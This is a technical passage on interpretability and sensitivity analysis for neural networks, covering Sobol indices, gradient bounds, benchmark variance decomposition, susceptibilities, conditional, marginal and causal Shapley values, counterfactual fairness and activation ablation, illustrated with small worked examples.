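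The estimator also depends on drawing the replacement from the right distribution. Suppose we apply the formula for the total index to the activation h, which is 1 in a quarter of cases. If we redraw h from its own distribution, the result is 1, which is correct because h alone determines the output. If we always set h to 0, the formula gives 2/3. If we always set it to 1, the formula gives 2, which is impossible for a share of the variance.

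*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) applies Jansen's formula to the components of language models and treats such impossible values as a warning. An estimate above 1 may mean that the components are not independent enough, that the replacement has put the network into an unusual state, or that the sample is too small. The paper computes the estimate in two ways, either replacing a component's output with its output from a similar prompt or setting it to zero. On prompts that asked GPT-2 small, an early language model, to recall facts, replacing one early component's output with that from a similar prompt did 2.3 times as much damage, on this scale, as setting it to zero. The paper's method, which compares the two estimates, ranked that component first of 24, while zeroing alone ranked it ninth.

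### A bound from gradients

Gradients offer a cheaper way to learn something about the total index. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1,

Tᵢ ≤ (1/π²) × E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(y)

The total index is at most 1/π², or about a tenth, of the mean squared gradient divided by the output's variance. *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) traces this result to a 2009 paper by Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko. In the small network, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 where the inputs add up to less than 1 and 0 elsewhere. Each region covers half of the possible inputs, so the mean squared gradient is 1/2. Dividing by the variance of 1/18 gives 9, and dividing by π² gives a bound of about 0.91. The true total index is 0.6, well below the bound. The bound is tighter for the plain sum x₁ + x₂, where it is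 0.61 and the total index is 0.5. For functions that are linear in each input, replacing 1/π² with 1/12 gives the total index exactly.

With 100 samples of a 10,000-pixel image, Jansen's estimator needs about a million forward passes. The gradient bound needs only 100 forward passes and 100 backward passes, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

But the bound is useful in only one direction. If the mean squared gradient is small enough, the total index must be small too, and an analyst can safely ignore the input for that population. A large mean squared gradient shows very little. Take the function

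f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000x₂)

The second term oscillates very rapidly with a tiny amplitude. Its mean squared gradient is about 50, compared with 1 for x₁, yet x₁ accounts for more than 99.9% of the output's variance. Ranking the two inputs by their gradients would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Duan and Ökten give a version of the bound for other distributions, but it still requires each input to have a probability density, which means that its values must be spread over a continuous range. Its constant can also be much larger than 1/π². For uniform inputs, the general formula gives a constant of 1, which raises the bound for the small network to 9 and makes it useless. Coin tosses have no density. If we still average the squared gradient over the four cases (taking the ReLU's slope at its corner as 0), we get 1/4, and the uniform formula gives an upper limit of 0.14, although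 the true total index is 0.67. The limit is wrong because the gradients describe tiny steps away from the four points, whereas the variance comes from jumps between them. Words are also separate items with nothing in between, so language models don't meet the density condition, and a bound of this kind doesn't carry over to replacing one word with another.

### Masks over one photograph

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), an early application of Sobol indices to large image networks, reduced the number of inputs by grouping pixels. It divided a photograph into an 11-by-11 grid and gave each of the 121 squares a number between 0 and 1. A square keeps its original pixels at 1, takes a baseline value such as black at 0, and is partly faded in between. The 121 numbers are the inputs of the analysis,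 and the network's score for the class of interest is the output. With 32 samples, Jansen's estimator takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network. RISE, the leading other method that used only the network's outputs, took 8,000.

The team judged the resulting maps on two benchmarks that were standard at the time. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if the pixel it ranks highest lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and a network called ResNet50, the total index succeeded 89.6% of the time and RISE 86.4%, while always choosing the centre of the picture succeeded 69.6% of the time. One method that looks inside the network reached 90.7%. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order of importance and measure how quickly the network's score falls, with lower results being better. On a version of the same network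 the results were:

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Total index | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 |
| RISE | 0.127 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.235 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0.350 |

The differences among the top three are too small to matter much. Occlusion's result is more interesting because it did worse than chance. Fel and colleagues argue that occluding one region at a time misses interactions between regions, as it did in the small network. The total index includes these interactions because the other squares are also partly hidden while one square changes.

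On text, where the masks kept or removed words in film reviews, the order was reversed. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, occlusion scored 0.531 and the total index 0.662 (lower is again better). The masks removed about half of the words in each review, including many that the classifier needed. Fel and colleagues reported a score of 0.527 for the total index when they used masks that removed far fewer words. The estimator was the same, so the improvement came from changing the distribution of masks.

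That distribution consists of masked versions of a single photograph. A high index for a square means that the score varies a lot when that square is faded at random. It doesn't show that the same part of the picture explains why scores differ between natural photographs. If the baseline is black, a square that is already black gets an index of exactly zero, even if its darkness identifies the object. Because the researchers drew the fading of each square independently, the inputs met the method's main assumption of independence, which the pixels of natural photographs would not have met.

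Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, also control the population, but the inputs they vary are whole-image alterations of the kind people use to enlarge training sets. This makes the list of inputs far shorter, and people can understand what each one means. The output they measure is the activation of an individual unit inside the network.

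### Questions, wordings and luck

Benchmarks for language models provide a more practical population. A model's score can depend on which questions somebody asks, how they word the prompt, and chance, because many models sample their words at random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates these sources. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, the analysis used 200 questions, four wordings of the prompt, three models, three settings for the randomness of sampling, and eight repeats. The variance of the average score divided as follows:

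| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Questions | 79.9% |
| Questions that suit one model better than another | 10.5% |
| Choice of model | 6.7% |
| Everything involving the wording | 2.7% |

Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, and repeating the same prompt was mostly a waste of money.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They altered prompts without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by paraphrasing. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the freely downloadable models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, the test Messing used, the changes accounted for over half of the variance across all the models.

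Both results can be right because they concern different outputs. Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average score, whereas Romanou and colleagues analyse whether a single answer is correct. For example, a model might take a test of two questions, each asked in two wordings. With one wording it gets only the first question right, and with the other it gets only the second right. The wording has no effect on the average score, which is 50% either way. But it decides whether the answer to each question is right, so it accounts for all of the variance in single answers. In a test with hundreds of questions, many such reversals cancel out, so they matter less to a company that wants to rank models than to a user who asks one question.

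The *Brittlebench* measure is a total index for wording. It is the variance across wordings of each question, averaged over questions and divided by the overall variance. The remainder, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the questions, is a first-order index for the question. The wording's share therefore includes every interaction between question and wording. It also includes chance variation, because the researchers ran each prompt once, so they describe their figure as an upper limit.

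The two populations of wordings also differ. Messing's four are all sensible prompts. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it didn't ask for the same kind of response. Including it, and marking the unfinished answers wrong, would have raised the share that involves wording from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to compare sensible ways of asking the question, but the 2.7% then applies only to sensible prompts.

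Chance probably explains only part of the large effects of wording on single answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings, and finds more disagreement between the wordings, except for a model that got only about 1% of the questions in one test right. But in creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance to repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. A researcher who runs each prompt once will mistake some of that variance for an effect of the prompt. Averaging several answers to each question removes much of the variance between runs, but it doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats separately.

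The ranking of sources differs between tasks. Messing also analysed a safety benchmark in which three other language models judged whether responses were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items for another 16.7%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its effect varied between judges, which added 12.4%.

### Shifting the training data

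A related technique measures sensitivity to the training data instead of to later inputs. For example, how a particular part of the network responds might have been different if slightly more of the training text had been computer code. Training a new network to test each such change would take a lot of computation, so *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect from an existing network, using a quantity called a susceptibility.

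They imagine a cloud of possible networks, each with its own setting w of the weights. Let L(w) be the loss, the average error in predicting the training data. A setting's probability is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−nβL(w))

where n is the amount of data, β is a constant, and the prior in practice keeps the cloud close to the trained network. Settings with a lower loss are more probable. Now replace a small share h of the data with new data. The loss becomes L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. For any quantity φ(w) that describes part of the network, the susceptibility is

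χ = (1/nβ) × the rate of change of the average of φ as h increases from 0

Baker and colleagues prove that this equals −Cov(φ, ΔL). The covariance over the original cloud is the average of φΔL minus the average of φ times the average of ΔL.

The proof differentiates the average of φ with respect to h. When h increases slightly, the factor exp(−nβL) for each setting changes in proportion to −nβΔL, which contributes −nβ times the average of φΔL to the derivative. Keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1 contributes +nβ times the average of φ multiplied by the average of ΔL. Dividing the total by nβ gives minus the covariance of φ and ΔL.

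For example, suppose there are two equally probable settings, the first with φ = 0 and ΔL = 1, and the second with φ = 1 and ΔL = 0. The product φΔL is 0 for both, and the averages of φ and ΔL are both 1/2, so the covariance is −1/4 and the susceptibility is 1/4. We can therefore tell, without adding the new data, that adding it would raise the average of φ, because it would favour the second setting, which predicts that data better.

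A susceptibility is a gradient rather than a share of variance, because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small shift. Like the bound on the total index, though, it links the response to a change with a statistic computed over a population, in this case a population of networks.

Baker and colleagues tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. For each head, φ was the increase in loss when only that head's weights varied. The team estimated how each head would respond to greater emphasis on each of many thousands of sampled tokens, and looked for the main patterns in this table of responses. The second-strongest pattern separated five heads from the other eleven. Researchers had identified the same five in earlier experiments as the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences.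 For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared before, the circuit helps to predict "Art" after the next "Prior". The separation appeared in all four networks that the team trained from different random starting points.

That match would be hard to get by luck, but the pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer's responses and 0.4% in the second's. The researchers also already knew which heads to look for, so it is less clear how much the method would reveal in a network that nobody had analyzed. Others have since put the method to practical use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reweight training data and so reduce biases in reward models (networks that score other models' responses).

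Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the susceptibility framework does not test whether the response is reproducible when training continues, because it averages over a sampled cloud and has no repeated training runs to compare. Truong ran such repeats, starting from saved copies of small networks that were learning modular addition (addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock). The experiment tripled the weight decay, a training setting, for 200 steps and repeated each continuation three times. After 500 steps, the differences between copies were much larger than those between repeats, with a reliability of 0.93, but the reliability fell over longer periods.

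This gap in the evidence for susceptibilities doesn't refute them. Truong changed the training procedure, not the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a susceptibility would have predicted the response. It does show that researchers can measure such responses reliably enough to compare them with predictions, at least in a small network.

The sampler explores the cloud by taking many small, noisy steps away from the trained weights. The theory assumes that it stays near them, but this can fail in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses the same kind of sampler for a related measurement and finds that the weights move well outside the local region. It therefore treats the results as responses to finite perturbations. They may still be informative, but they can no longer be interpreted with a formula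 for vanishingly small changes.

### What an index supports

Analysts in other fields have two standard uses for these indices, which Scholbeck and colleagues call factor prioritisation and factor fixing. Prioritisation means ranking the inputs to decide which deserve attention. If an engineer can measure only one uncertain input more precisely, choosing the one with the largest first-order index should, on average, reduce the output's variance the most. Fixing means finding inputs that hardly affect the output, so that the analyst can simplify the model by holding them constant. These inputs need a total index close to zero, because an input with no main effect may still affect the output through interactions, as the wording did in the two-question test.

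Either conclusion applies to the population as a whole. In the small network with fair coins, x₁ has a total index of 2/3, but changing it does nothing at (1, 1) and changes the output completely at (1, 0). Rare events are an even greater problem. Suppose we add a third input that equals 1 once in a thousand cases and then forces the output to 0. Its total index is about 0.4%, so an analyst screening for unimportant inputs might well discard it, although it completely controls the output whenever it equals 1. Variance is the wrong measure of importance if the rare case is dangerous.

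A good deal of history supports Scholbeck and colleagues' claim that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis. The breakdown into main effects and interactions goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Machine learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as the partial dependence plot, which for independent inputs is the curve f₀ + f₁(x₁). Ablation analysis, in which researchers remove or alter one setting at a time, is very close to engineers' one-factor-at-a-time methods. Grouping inputs, as Fel and colleagues did with their squares, had already been an important topic in sensitivity analysis for decades.

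The claim leaves out the question of how a network produces its output. In the formal account that Scholbeck and colleagues give, an explanation always describes how the features influence the predictions. They do allow a system to consist of several connected models, so an analyst could treat each layer as a separate model and study the activations. But indices for the inputs cannot do that work, because they depend only on the function and the population. The network

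y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

has the same output as the original for all inputs that aren't negative, so its indices are the same for every population in the tables above. Inside, however, it has two activations instead of one. At (1, 1), setting the first of them to zero changes the output from 1 to −1. In the original network, the only activation is already zero at (1, 1), so setting it to zero changes nothing.

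## Correlated inputs and the causes behind them

The inputs to a real network are seldom independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and people with high incomes tend to have large savings. Correlation of this kind distorts the indices, as the small network shows. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each still equal 1 half of the time, but now they tend to match. The indices are the same for both inputs:

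| Chance that x₁ and x₂ match | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

When x₁ and x₂ always match, either one determines the output, so learning x₁ removes all of the variance and its first-order index is 1. But x₁ adds no information once x₂ is known, so its total index is 0. The same holds for x₂, so an analyst who discards every input with a total index of 0 would discard both and have no inputs left.

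Jansen's estimator has a different problem, which is that it redraws x₁ independently of x₂. If the two always match, it runs the network on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), and gives 1/2 for both indices when the right answers are 1 and 0. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes a population in which only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur. When x₁ is 1, x₂ must be 0, so a researcher cannot change x₂ alone without creating an input that never occurs.

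Statisticians have tried to extend the breakdown into main effects and interactions so that it covers dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur object that the extension fails for many ordinary populations, including normally distributed variables with any correlation, and that it can give an input negative importance. That input would then rank below one that the function never uses, whose importance is zero. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, discuss a safer rule for discarding inputs. The analyst calculates an input's total index with and without what the input shares with the others, and discards the input only if both results are zero. For each of the matching inputs the results are 1 and 0, so the analyst would keep them both.

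### Sharing the credit

Both pairs of researchers favour Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. Here the members are inputs, and v is the value of knowing a particular set of them. With two inputs, the credit for x₂ is

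φ₂ = ½ [v(x₂) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(x₁ and x₂) − v(x₁)]

This is the only rule with four properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member who never changes the value gets none, and a member's credit in two games combined is the sum of their credits in each. Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets, so software usually samples them.

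Shapley's rule leaves the choice of v open. Owen and Prieur set v to the output variance that a set of inputs explains. Each input in the small network then gets half of the variance in every row of the table. No input to any function can get a negative share, but an input that the function doesn't use can get a positive one. For example, if the output is x₁, and x₂ is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, x₂ gets 32% of the variance.

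### Two ways to leave an input out

Most people meet Shapley values as explanations of a single prediction. In that case, v(T) is the output to expect when only the inputs in a set T are known, and the software has to average over the rest. There are two common ways to do so:

conditional: E[f | X_T = x_T]

marginal: E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses a table of data to show how the conditional and marginal averages differ. The analyst computes the conditional average from only the rows that match the known values, and the marginal average from every row after overwriting the known columns with those values. If the inputs are independent, the two averages are equal.

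Janzing and colleagues equate the marginal average with E[f | do(X_T = x_T)]. An intervention changes only the number fed to the algorithm, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution, including any correlations among themselves. Setting x₁ to 1 therefore tells us nothing about x₂, even when observing that x₁ is 1 would.

They show what is at stake with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an object with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected outputs are:

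| Known inputs | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two choices differ only in the row for x₂. Under the conditional choice, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, so x₂ gets a credit of ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, although the function ignores it. Under the marginal choice, x₂ gets ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. The credit for x₁, which the function does use, is 1/4 under the conditional choice and 1/2 under the marginal one.

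An unused input can get credit without being a perfect copy of a used one. Rozenfeld considers a weighted sum of two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If one input has a weight of zero, its conditional credit is ρ/2 times its own value times the other input's weight.

### The case for each choice

Janzing and colleagues want an attribution to describe the algorithm, and an input that the algorithm ignores can't be a cause of its output. SHAP's creators had defined their values with conditional averages and computed marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse. The software has largely adopted the marginal choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version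 for models built from decision trees, use it by default.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear functions, taking the correct credit for an input to be its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Conditional Shapley values differed from this standard. But for a linear function, the standard is the marginal Shapley value itself, so the experiments show how much the two kinds of Shapley value differ but can't show which is better.

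The main objection to marginal values is that computing them requires running the network on inputs that never occur. Rozenfeld notes that if the inputs are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, some runs will include licensed drivers who are too young to drive. The network's output for such a person is an extrapolation and may be nonsense. Someone could also exploit these runs, for example by building a model that gives harmless outputs on impossible inputs. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, acknowledge that such attacks can hide a model's biases from the explanation.

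The copied example contains a simple case of this. The functions f = x₁ and f = x₂ have the same output on every input that occurs, but at (1, 1) marginal values give all the credit to x₁ for the first function and to x₂ for the second. If x₂ recorded a customer's race and x₁ were a perfect copy, a bank could reduce the credit for race to zero by switching its model from x₂ to x₁, without changing any decision. Conditional values would be 1/4 for each input before and after the switch. The switch would affect decisions only if the two columns stopped matching, and marginal values would then be the better guide to what the bank's model would do.

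Defenders of conditional values also argue that an input can matter through another input. Michiels and colleagues apply the function f = x₁ to two cases. In the first, the function predicts whether a convict will reoffend, x₁ records whether the convict has reoffended before, and x₂ is race. The convict needs to know that the formula doesn't use race. In the second, the function predicts a heart attack, x₁ is a high heart rate, and x₂ is obesity. The patient should be told about obesity, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

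The hospital example is persuasive because obesity affects heart rate, but conditional values don't show which input affects which. They would also give credit to a patient's grey hair if it went with a high heart rate, even though dyeing the hair would not lower the heart rate. Rozenfeld shows that, for two inputs, the conditional value is the average of two causal answers, one that assumes x₁ affects x₂ and one that assumes x₂ affects x₁. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values are fundamentally flawed. That is right if people read them as causes, but they remain a reasonable measure of how much information an input gives about the output.

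### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on what the user wants to describe. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist who trains a model on patients' genes wants to know about the disease and may not need the model afterwards.

For the loan case, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the features to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they measured (the log odds), and a feature's marginal value is the change that results from setting it to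 its average. The experiment does confirm that marginal values show how the model would respond if somebody edited the application form.

For the biological case, the researchers used real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia, but simulated the response to a drug so that they would know the right answer. They set the response to the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They first trained a type of model that tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and little or none on the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model had left out. The researchers then switched to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the attribution method no longer had to spread the credit. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore sometimes change the model instead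 of the attribution method.

Another of their examples shows that conditional values depend on which inputs the analyst lists. A model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of inputs to be explained, it received credit even though the model never used it, and the credit for the other inputs fell. They suggest this could help find models that rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, but concede that simply checking the correlations would also work.

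The label "true to the data" may be too strong for conditional values. Michiels and colleagues point out that these values still depend on the model, which may have missed relationships in the data.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third variant the clearest, although it produces even more impossible combinations of inputs. It draws every missing input separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing inputs.

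### The average effect of setting an input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also intervene on the numbers fed to the network. Their average causal effect is the expected output under do(x₁ = α) minus the average of that expected output over every α, rather than a share of the difference between one prediction and the average. In the small network, setting x₁ to α gives an output of α when x₂ is 0 and 1 when x₂ is 1. Each value of x₂ occurs half of the time, so the expected output is (1 + α)/2, which averages 3/4 as α goes from 0 to 1. The average causal effect is therefore 1/4 for x₁ = 1 and −1/4 for x₁ = 0.

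These figures are the same whether the inputs are independent or always match, because the intervention breaks the match. By contrast, the first-order index of x₁ is 1/3 when the inputs are independent and 1 when they always match.

A gradient is a special case of their individual effect, not of this average one. At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0, while the average causal effect of x₁ = 1 is 1/4. Averaging the gradient over x₂ relates the two. For x₁ between 0 and 1, the gradient is 1 when x₂ is 0 and 0 when x₂ is 1, and the mean, 1/2, is the slope of (1 + α)/2.

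Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified long sequences with 98.9% accuracy. They had designed the sequences so that only the first three numbers were relevant to the right answer. Integrated gradients gave positive credit to all three, but the average causal effect gave none to the third. To check this result, they replaced the third number with random noise in a million sequences, and no predictions changed. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, and replacing the second changed nine. The network had evidently learned to classify the sequences without using the third number.

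The method assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a cause. This is reasonable for photographs, where painting over one pixel doesn't change its neighbours. The assumption fails for a network whose outputs become its later inputs, such as one that predicts an aircraft's path second by second. For such a network, the researchers fix the early value and run the network forward, so that the later inputs change accordingly. This works because the network itself computes how earlier inputs affect later ones. If the inputs affect one another outside the network, somebody has to specify how.

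### The form and the applicant

Imagine a lender whose applicants belong to one of two groups, recorded as G = 0 or G = 1. In this invented population, an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, and the lender's score, are

income := 30 + 10G

score := income / 10

The application form has a field for G, but the score doesn't use it. An applicant with G = 0 has an income of 30 and a score of 3. If a clerk changes the G field to 1, the income on the form stays at 30 and the score stays at 3. But if the applicant had belonged to the other group, the income would have been 40 and the score 4.

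Both changes are interventions on G, but one changes only what the form records, while the other changes G in the world. In the court example from Michiels and colleagues, giving race no credit would show only that the formula doesn't use the race field. They go further and say it would show that the model has no racial bias.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring the world back in. They use the same sharing rule, and they also define v(T) as the expected output under do(X_T = x_T), but they treat the inputs as the real features. Setting G to 1 therefore changes income if, and only if, the causal graph has an arrow from G to income. If half of all applicants belong to each group, the average score is 3.5. An applicant with G = 1 scores 4, which leaves half a point to share out:

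| Method | Credit to G | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if G affects income | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if both have a shared cause and neither affects the other | 0 | 1/2 |

If G affects income, setting G before income raises the expected score from 3.5 to 4, and setting it after income adds nothing, so its average credit is 1/4. Heskes and colleagues split such credit into a direct part, from changing the input itself, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other inputs. All of G's credit is indirect because G changes the score only through income.

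*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects to averaging over orders in which an effect comes before its cause. The asymmetric Shapley value, an existing alternative, uses only orders in which causes come first, so it would give G the whole half-point and income nothing. Heskes and colleagues warn that this value can change abruptly for no good reason. Take a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes neither the coins nor the function, but the asymmetric credits become 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second.

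To illustrate the causal version, Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. On both days, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so they could reflect that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. This seems closer to how a person would explain the two predictions, though the researchers left it to future studies to test whether users agree.

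The user has to supply the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues describe four graphs for the same two features that are all consistent with the same data but call for different explanations. With their software, the user can give a rough causal order (in the bicycle example, the long-term trend, then season, then weather) instead of every arrow. The user must also say whether features at the same stage influence one another or share a hidden cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses algorithms that estimate causal relationships from data. This saves the user some work, but the algorithms need further assumptions to choose among graphs that fit the data equally well.

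### Counterfactual fairness

The lender may also want to know whether a particular applicant would have scored differently as a member of the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person and given what we know about them, changing a protected attribute such as race in the causal model does not change the distribution of predictions.

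To make the lending example less rigid, let income be 30 + 10G + U, where U stands for everything else that affects a person's income. Consider an applicant with G = 0, an income of 35 and a score of 3.5. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from the evidence. Here U must be 5.
2. Set G to 1 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream. Income becomes 45 and the score 4.5.

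The score isn't counterfactually fair, even though it ignores G. Now suppose the lender uses (income − 10G)/10 instead. The applicant scores 3.5 in either group, but the lender has to use G to achieve this. The two tests therefore give opposite verdicts:

| Score | Effect of changing the G field from 0 to 1 | Effect of a real difference in G |
|---|---|---|
| income / 10 | 0 | +1 |
| (income − 10G) / 10 | −1 | 0 |

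An auditor who only edited forms would approve the score that passes on the income gap and reject the one that removes it. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race corrects this, because the insurer can then work out how much of the preference for red is due to aggression.

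The safest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. There may be none. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year law school grades from a survey of 21,790 American students, and they thought that race and sex influenced both the entrance test and earlier grades. They therefore assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affects all the scores but is independent of race and sex, estimated it for each student, and predicted from that. A second version used the part of each score that race and sex didn't predict. The typical errors were:

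| Inputs to the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Everything except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Parts of the scores not predicted by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy is small. To check whether the two ordinary models were fair, the researchers used their own causal model to generate imaginary students of a different race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, while changing sex made little difference. The test assumes that the causal model is correct, so these results are only as reliable as that model.

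Some critics doubt that race can be a cause, since nobody can assign it. Kusner and colleagues treat "setting race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which people can make. For example, researchers have randomised the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. That experiment resembles changing the race field on the form, and it wouldn't reveal an income gap that arose earlier in the applicant's life.

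A more serious problem is that parts of the causal model's equations can't be tested, even with unlimited experiments. Suppose a yes-or-no feature X equals 1 for half of each group. In one model, X equals a coin toss U for everyone. In a second model, X equals U for people with G = 0 and 1 − U for people with G = 1. Both models predict the same records, and both predict that assigning people to either group would leave half of them with X = 1. But changing a person's G would leave their X unchanged in the first model and flip it in the second. A lender who bases decisions on X is therefore counterfactually fair only in the first model.

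Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same distribution in each group and so needs no causal graph. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for a predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can find a causal model that fits the data but in which the predictor is unfair. The coin example confirms Silva's claim. Decisions based on X satisfy parity in both models, but in one of them every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

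## Replacing a network's internal activations

Researchers overwrite activations while a network runs to find which internal parts produce its output, which tests on the inputs cannot show. This avoids one difficulty of studying attributes such as race or income, because a researcher can set an activation directly and the weights determine everything that follows.

The small network needs a second internal part before it can show much. Suppose it has two hidden units that copy the inputs:

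h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

Its outputs are the same as before.

### Ablation

To ablate an activation, a researcher runs the network on an input, then runs it again on the same input with the activation replaced by a new value. The later layers recompute from the new value, and the change in output is the effect of the ablation. In zero ablation, the new value is 0. In mean ablation, it is the activation's average over a reference set of inputs, and in resample ablation, it is the activation's value on another, randomly chosen input.

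If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, ablating h₁ gives these outputs:

| Input | Normal output | h₁ set to 0 | h₁ set to its mean, 1/2 | h₁ resampled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Zero ablation lowers the average output by a quarter. The other two leave it unchanged, because the rise at (0, 0) cancels the fall at (1, 0), so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that h₁ does nothing.

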